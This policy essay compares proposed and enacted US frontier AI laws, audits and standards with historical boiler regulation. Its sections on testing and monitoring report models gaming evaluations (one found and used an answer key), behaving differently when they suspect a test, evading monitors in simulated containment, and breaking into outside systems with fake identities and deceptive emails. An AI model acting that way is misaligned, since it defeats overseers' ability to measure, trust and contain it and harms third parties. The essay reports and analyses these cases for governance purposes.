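Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting government agencies start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the result. The agencies could begin by making the companies' best existing commitments a minimum requirement. They would need enough technical staff to choose well, but at least someone outside the industry would be responsible for the choice.

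### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53. Besides publishing their plans, companies would have had to take reasonable precautions and avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Legislators replaced that text before it took effect. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows SB 53 and does not ban such releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

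Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The table shows where the three laws differ and is based mainly on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
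| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
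| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York's new office, part of the state's financial regulator, can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. It can also add reporting requirements without new legislation, and it charges developers for its running costs.

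Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as versions of one template. Boiler makers had to lobby for decades to get such uniformity, but AI developers had most of it from the start. They can write one framework for all three states and probably reuse much of it for the EU.

The audits in Illinois are the most important difference. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to experts in frontier AI safety and to see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must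 publish a summary and a redacted copy.

According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, late amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, what the audit would cover and how confidential information would be protected. Legislators also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the independence and the expertise the law requires.

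An audit could catch a developer that skips a promised test, which outsiders would struggle to discover. But the auditor checks compliance, and the law does not require it to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who loses little if a model later causes a disaster. A boiler insurer, by contrast, had to pay for the damage if its inspector was wrong.

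### A rule the company can rewrite

All three states make a developer's own framework binding but let the developer change it. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval. If a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold and the promised safeguards were not ready, the company could raise the threshold, release the model, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

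The public explanation is some deterrent, since journalists, employees and customers can compare the old and new versions of the framework. The EU's system offers more protection because a provider that weakens its framework must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act. The American laws set no minimum that the rewritten framework must meet.

Developers had already made large changes to their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce this and to remain more protective than the competitor. It also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. That September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards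 were not ready. It argued that pausing alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. SB 53 was in force by then, but it required only that Anthropic publish the new policy and justify the change.

Some of these revisions were probably sensible. The first frameworks relied on guesses about which tests would work, and a law that prevented changes to the 2023 text would have preserved the bad guesses too. ASME also relaxed its boiler rules in the 1990s, but only after a review of the evidence, and no manufacturer could make that decision alone.

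A developer can dispute what its framework means even without rewriting it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying those safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. As with promises made under NIST's framework, vaguer wording is safer for the company.

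### The case for disclosure

The main defence of these laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write better ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the idea and argues that rules written too early could entrench bad practices, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write later rules.

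Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One author now works for Anthropic, one adviser works for OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Their argument does not simply favour the companies, however, because they call SB 53 a first step and want California to get better at evaluating models and make sure that it learns of serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

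SB 53 could produce records as useful as the boiler insurers' lists of defects, but much of the evidence will stay secret. Incident reports and companies' assessments of the risks from internal use of their models are exempt from California's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary, starting on 1 January 2027. Because there are only a handful of large AI developers, the details most useful to engineers could reveal which company was involved, so the office may have to leave them out.

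## Who is drafting frontier AI standards, and who would make them binding

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to explain how they use outside standards, but do not specify a standard for frontier models. Several groups are drafting documents that could serve as one.

In the United States, NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would write the centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

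A joint ISO and IEC committee on AI wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Each national standards body has one vote on the committee's drafts, so the United States and China have no more say in the vote than countries without a frontier developer. In Europe, JTC 21 is still writing standards for high-risk systems, and the EU relies on its Code of Practice for frontier models.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report by a Chinese-led group for the World Internet Conference, makes proposals specifically for frontier models. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance and having a way to shut the system down. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, among others, but the report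 does not represent the position of any organisation or country. The proposals are not yet a draft standard, though a standards body could take them up.

| Text | Who writes it | Who votes | What it covers | What could give it force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's revised framework and CAISI's guidance | Federal staff | Nobody; the agency decides | AI risk in general, and tests of advanced models | State laws that cite NIST, federal contracts or a new statute |
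| Federal threshold for "covered frontier models" | Security agencies | Nobody; the director of the National Security Agency decides | Hacking ability | A statute making review compulsory |
| Internal standards promised to the White House | Apparently each of six companies | Nobody outside the company | Controls on a company's own models | State laws, if the company publishes them in its safety framework |
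| ISO/IEC standards | Experts from national delegations | National standards bodies | Management of AI in general | Contracts, certification and laws that cite them |
| European harmonised standards | JTC 21 | National standards bodies | High-risk systems | Citation in the Official Journal |
| World Internet Conference proposals | Academics, companies and institutes | Nobody | Frontier risks and how countries could coordinate | Adoption by a government or standards body |

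### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after declining to sign an earlier version. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he had cancelled a signing event with technology executives, saying the earlier text might threaten America's lead over China. The final order gives the government 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected.

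*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) required several agencies to set up a review process within 60 days. They had to develop a classified measure of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST, which would normally lead on technical standards, has only a consulting role through the Commerce Department.

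A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The order sets no minimum wait between this limited release and the public launch. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for AI models.

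The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The EU's code and California's law cover both dangers.

Secrecy would become a bigger problem if Congress made the review compulsory, because the government would then need a way to tell companies what the threshold is. There is good reason for some secrecy, since attackers could learn from a published test which abilities matter most, and developers could use it to train their models to score just below the threshold.

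The government also had more power over releases than the order implies. In June it subjected Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to export controls, which effectively took them off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with the company to improve security before making the models available again. OpenAI and Google both involved the government before their July releases. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer might reasonably doubt that the review was optional.

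### What came of the talks with companies

In early July, the Financial Times reported that the US government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. An announcement could reportedly come within a week.

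The companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to a voluntary framework, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes some of its contents, based on press reports and people familiar with the talks. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it.

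During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's employees have limited access. This could be the framework's most useful feature, because most earlier proposals barely addressed companies' own use of unreleased models, and an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That exempts the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials. The exemption could help American companies that release open models by sparing them a review, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that look government-approved.

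Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "secret, voluntary rules", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work so that the public could question it. Smaller developers feared that the largest companies were helping to write rules that would shape the market. By contrast, the home builders' private deal with the ICC affected codes that were public.

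A more public agreement followed on 29 September, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed an accord with Trump. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord also left open the possibility that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

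The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to hold a first board review. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

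According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, but the accord apparently lets each company set its own minimum standards. If a large developer puts these standards in its published safety framework, California can fine it for ignoring them. But perhaps only its board, its auditor and the White House will know whether it follows standards kept in an internal manual.

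### The proposals before Congress

Three detailed proposals in Congress would go much further. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Maria Cantwell has published a separate set of principles.

| Proposal | Who would write the safety standards | Who would test models | Who could block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
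|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Nobody; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government | Revised bill from Trahan, without a Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Presumably the new regulator | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
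| Cantwell's framework | NIST | The government and third parties | Undecided | Principles without legislative text |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four other sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the introduced version as pending in committee. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), a Commerce Department official would have written rules on what developers' safety frameworks must contain and licensed private organisations to assess the largest developers.

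*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the July version also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. The post adds that the bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

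The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute could still matter to a company that the government turned down, because it could give the company written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also require companies to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18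 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

Cantwell wants NIST to write the standards, with continuous testing and independent audits to check compliance. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties might be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. The framework is hard to judge without knowing what happens to a model that fails. If a developer could release the model anyway and pay a fine, Cantwell's standards would be much weaker than Schiff's approval requirement, even if NIST's tests were better.

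Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Requiring the government to go to court would protect companies from arbitrary bans, a real concern after June's export controls, but the government would have to prove a danger that experts may not yet know how to measure. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

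None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, and Cantwell may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, but the president could still veto a bill.

### Whether government should write the standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They also wanted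 compulsory independent audits and examination of models before companies use them internally.

The government may not have enough qualified people to test frontier models. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. CAISI could not have blocked a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could have released the model anyway. The requirement's effect would therefore have depended on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Giving CAISI the power to block models would strengthen the requirement, but an understaffed office could then delay safe models for months.

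The letter's evidence is stronger for making standards compulsory than for having government draft them. California could punish people who broke the ASME boiler code, even though the state did not write it. A federal regulator could also adopt a privately written standard, provided it could reject or change the weak parts. Government drafting doesn't guarantee public scrutiny either. Officials agreed the text of the August framework with companies and then kept it secret.

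Mueller and Yoo argue against waiting for an ideal system, one that is democratic, expert, specific, fast and cheap to enforce, because these aims conflict. Public consultation takes time, for example, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice, and call private standards the best "second-best" option. Companies can learn which of several competing standards works, and a standard can cross borders without a treaty. They note that standards already govern the internet, mobile networks and encryption.

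These examples make private standards look more reliable than they may be for AI safety. A phone that doesn't follow the network standard can't make calls, so its maker loses customers immediately. A developer that skips an expensive test for biological risks may lose no customers and might release its model earlier. If something goes wrong, most of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that private standards are not binding and could lead to a race to the bottom. Someone outside the market would have to pressure developers to comply, as states and insurers did for boilers.

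### Private evaluators under public licence

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts take a middle course by having private organisations do the testing under government supervision. A regulator could license several evaluators, let them compete, and withdraw the licence of any that tested badly. Private evaluators could specialise and pay higher salaries than a government agency. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff supports independent monitors inside AI companies and wants the law to require them everywhere, not only at companies that volunteer.

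However, if developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators might compete to be lenient, since a strict one could lose clients to a more lenient one. The problem would be worse in frontier AI than in most industries because evaluators would have so few potential clients. Only six companies signed the September accord, and an evaluator that worked for two of them might not survive losing one.

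The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have partly addressed this by requiring Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on whether evaluators remained independent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, links this provision to lessons from finance. A yearly report might reveal a general decline in standards but would probably come too late to stop a particular release. The regulator could remove more of the incentive by assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose them.

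Testing can also be dangerous. Nolan reports that an outside company, Irregular, misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and gave the model unintended internet access. The model then broke into another company's system and made unauthorised changes. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave two models internet access and turned off some safeguards for its tests, during which it counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. Any licence should therefore cover both how evaluators contain the models they test and how well they measure them, and government evaluators should have to meet the same requirements.

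### One federal law or many state laws

Londono of the Cato Institute argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal AI law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, also wants a federal standard to deal with state laws. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, similarly praised uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

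Frontier developers do not yet face a patchwork of state laws on the scale that boiler makers did. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the safety framework requirements in the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act closely tracked the state laws, which already resemble one another. A federal law that copied those requirements and blocked further state laws would therefore save companies little paperwork now, and would mainly protect them from stricter state laws in the future.

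Those later laws could conflict. If one state required a developer to give auditors full access to a model and another restricted who could see it, the developer might be unable to obey both. Congress could override only the state rules that make it impossible to comply with another law.

The coalition wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and warns Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Lee County's experience with federal flood rules supports the warning. Florida's building code offers a possible compromise, because local governments can make it stricter but have to justify each change. Similarly, a state could require an extra AI test if the state showed that the federal rules missed a danger. Other states would then have evidence about whether the test was worth copying.

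## Whether frontier AI can be specified, inspected and revised as boilers were

A regulator can block dangerous models only if somebody can tell them from safe ones. Boiler inspectors could identify unsafe boilers with a pressure formula based on a known way of failing and on things they could measure. Nobody has a comparable formula for frontier models. It is also unclear who would inspect the models, or how long a rule would stay useful as they improve.

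### Thresholds without a gauge

The nearest equivalent to a boiler's pressure limit is a capability threshold in a developer's safety framework. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a number. The company crosses it when its models' capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause of the acceleration.

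In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company probably already had. Cotra works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity and relied on the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's progress on one index of capabilities was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

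An inspector could settle a dispute about a boiler's pressure by reading the gauge. To apply Anthropic's threshold, somebody has to choose an index and a baseline, then decide how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations. Too much pressure makes a boiler burst, but nobody knows what would go wrong at Anthropic's threshold.

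### What test results can support

Other thresholds depend on tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current methods assess both unreliably. One reason is that some models can detect tests.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also looked for internal signs that a model had recognised a test. It found them in about 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of a test for destructive coding, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

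A model could recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found more direct evidence that recognition affects behaviour. They trained models to take fewer covert actions, but the models took more when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use an invented example to show how this could defeat a legal limit. Suppose a rule lets a model scheme against its users in at most 10 per cent of cases, and the model does so in 5 per cent of tests. If the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 per cent. The test result seemed to leave a safety factor of two, but the real rate is two and a half times the limit. Boiler makers also had to allow for hidden flaws, but they could use decades of service records to judge whether their margin was big enough.

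It is uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The episodes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode a model reasoned that the right response might be to refuse, then followed the instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and another that found small effects at most. A regulator therefore can't apply one standard correction to every score.

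*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that a result in one format does not predict the size of the gap. If a standard set a pass mark without specifying the format, a developer could choose the format that made its model look safest.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems have a similar gap. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl et al., 2025) points out that the AI Act requires "robustness" without setting metrics or acceptable limits, and argues that the planned standards are still too general to fill the gap. The right measure depends on the use. A filter for children's videos should keep harmful ones out even if it blocks some harmless ones, while a shop might accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters. JTC 21's robustness standard was still a working draft in early 2026.

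Developers can also monitor models in use, but this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated containment, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

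*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how developers can use past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with what happens after release. If the forecasts proved accurate over many releases, regulators would have something like a boiler's service record. But the method is hardest to apply to models that use tools, and a sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to include the rare events that could cause a catastrophe.

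### Who could be the inspector

California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws in 2026 to encourage or require independent evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how they differ. In California, evaluators can earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no company has to hire one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five evaluators. Only Illinois requires large frontier developers to be audited.

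Elsewhere the developer mostly decides who the evaluators are, what they test, who pays and what the public learns. Some evaluators have had very little time to reach conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" access, and Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Evaluators inside the company should see more, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing their findings have already begun.

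METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that an evaluator may be unable to publish much of what it sees. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But other engineers can't check the reasoning or learn from it, as engineers could from the lists of defects that boiler insurers published.

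*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers control access to their models, and that outsiders who probe a model uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats. Many rigorous audits need more access than the ability to send a model questions and read its answers.

Even an evaluator with full access may have a financial interest in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit and that the rest of the team disclose any shares. This is a compromise, because few people understand frontier models and a strict rule on shareholdings might exclude many of them. Boiler inspection was a teachable skill, so a state could examine and certify hundreds of inspectors.

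Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation, want evaluators to be paid through a common fund instead of directly by their clients. This would remove much of an evaluator's incentive to please a client. They also want each finding to apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use. This limit is sound, but it would make inspection much more expensive than it was for boilers, because a developer can update its model at any time, whereas a stamped boiler changed only through wear.

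### Who could be the insurer

The Hartford company inspected boilers carefully because it paid when they exploded. It could also estimate how often that would happen, because about one American boiler in 500 exploded each year in the late nineteenth century. An insurer can't estimate the risk of a frontier AI catastrophe in the same way, because there are only a handful of developers and none of their models has yet caused one.

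An early Hartford policy might cost 1 per cent of the cover each year. At that rate, a developer would pay $10 million a year to insure against $1 billion of damage, the threshold for a catastrophic loss under California's law. If all six companies that signed the White House accord bought such a policy, the insurer would need almost 17 years of premiums to cover one loss of that size, even if it spent nothing on inspections. Nobody knows whether 1 per cent is the right price, but with so few customers an insurer would need huge reserves or a government willing to cover the largest losses.

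Insurance is easier to offer for ordinary failures. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer can compare a chatbot's error rate with its rate when the policy began. Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, for use from January 2026. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it, so the most dangerous models may go without insurers' inspectors, the first kind that boilers had.

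### Ten doublings in one code cycle

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the length of the tasks a model can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and the figure is for tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time.

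The electrical code has a new edition every 36 months. At METR's rate, that is enough time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase. By contrast, the typical pressure of steam engines went through less than one and a half doublings in the 40 years to 1890.

| Interval | Where it comes from | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | California's deadline for publishing a changed safety framework | 1.2 times |
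| 6 months | Assessments under the July version of the FRONTIER Act | 3 times |
| 12 months | Audits in Illinois | 10 times |
| 18 months | Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 32 times |
| 36 months | One edition of the electrical code | About 1,000 times |
| 48 months | The European Commission's target for writing a standard | About 10,000 times |

Small errors in the doubling time make a large difference over three years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Changes of up to 10 per cent either way would put the three-year figure between about 550 and 2,200. The trend could also slow down or speed up.

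Estimates for individual models are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A measurement of plate thickness with that much uncertainty would be of little use to a boiler inspector.

Task length is also an uneven measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Success on tasks that a computer can check may not carry over to messier work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most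 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Risk may not grow in proportion to any of these measures. A model that can work a thousand times longer is not necessarily a thousand times more dangerous, because harm also depends on who can use it, what systems it can reach and which safeguards work. But some dangers may appear suddenly. A short answer that supplies the missing step in making a weapon could do more harm than months of competent programming.

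Not every rule goes out of date with each doubling. When a factory wanted higher pressure, the boiler's builder could use thicker plate and recalculate the limit with the same ASME formula. An AI rule could similarly require stronger safeguards as measured capabilities rose, but it would rely on capability tests, whose results are very uncertain.

Standards bodies and governments have faster tools than a new edition, but each tool has drawbacks. The NFPA can amend its electrical code between editions, but only for urgent matters, as Carlon found. Official interpretations can be quicker still, since a committee only has to answer a letter. But they can only clarify a rule, not add a test for a danger it doesn't cover, and the Hydrolevel case showed how easily an insider can misuse them.

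Agencies can issue guidance on new dangers without rewriting their main framework, as NIST did with its Generative AI Profile. Guidance doesn't bind anyone by itself, but a change can take legal effect immediately if a statute cites the latest version, as in Texas. The director of the National Security Agency could probably move fastest, by changing the classified threshold for "covered frontier models", but outsiders couldn't tell whether the change was sensible.

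### Acting early or waiting

Those who want to wait can point to rules that required the wrong thing, such as the controversial safety guard the Treasury imposed on steamboats. A weak AI standard could do more damage if legislators also made compliance a legal defence. Companies that had paid to comply would have reason to resist a better rule. Developers could also train models to pass a fixed test. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hide the signs a test is meant to detect without behaving any better in use, and argue for changing the tests regularly.

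Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend gathering evidence before writing stricter rules, which makes sense if the evidence arrives before a catastrophe does. Boiler engineers learned from thousands of explosions, most of which damaged one boat or one factory while other boilers kept running. Even the Brockton explosion, which killed enough people to count as catastrophic under California's AI law, was confined to one site, and Massachusetts had boiler rules three years later. Developers run many copies of the same AI model at once, so the first serious accident could harm people in many places before anyone understood the flaw, including people who had never used the product.

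Standards can also emerge while public bodies wait. Mueller and Yoo note that one company's product can become the standard because it is so widely used, as happened with Nvidia's CUDA software for training AI. If no public body acts, a leading developer's safety tests could become the norm in the same way, without input from outsiders.

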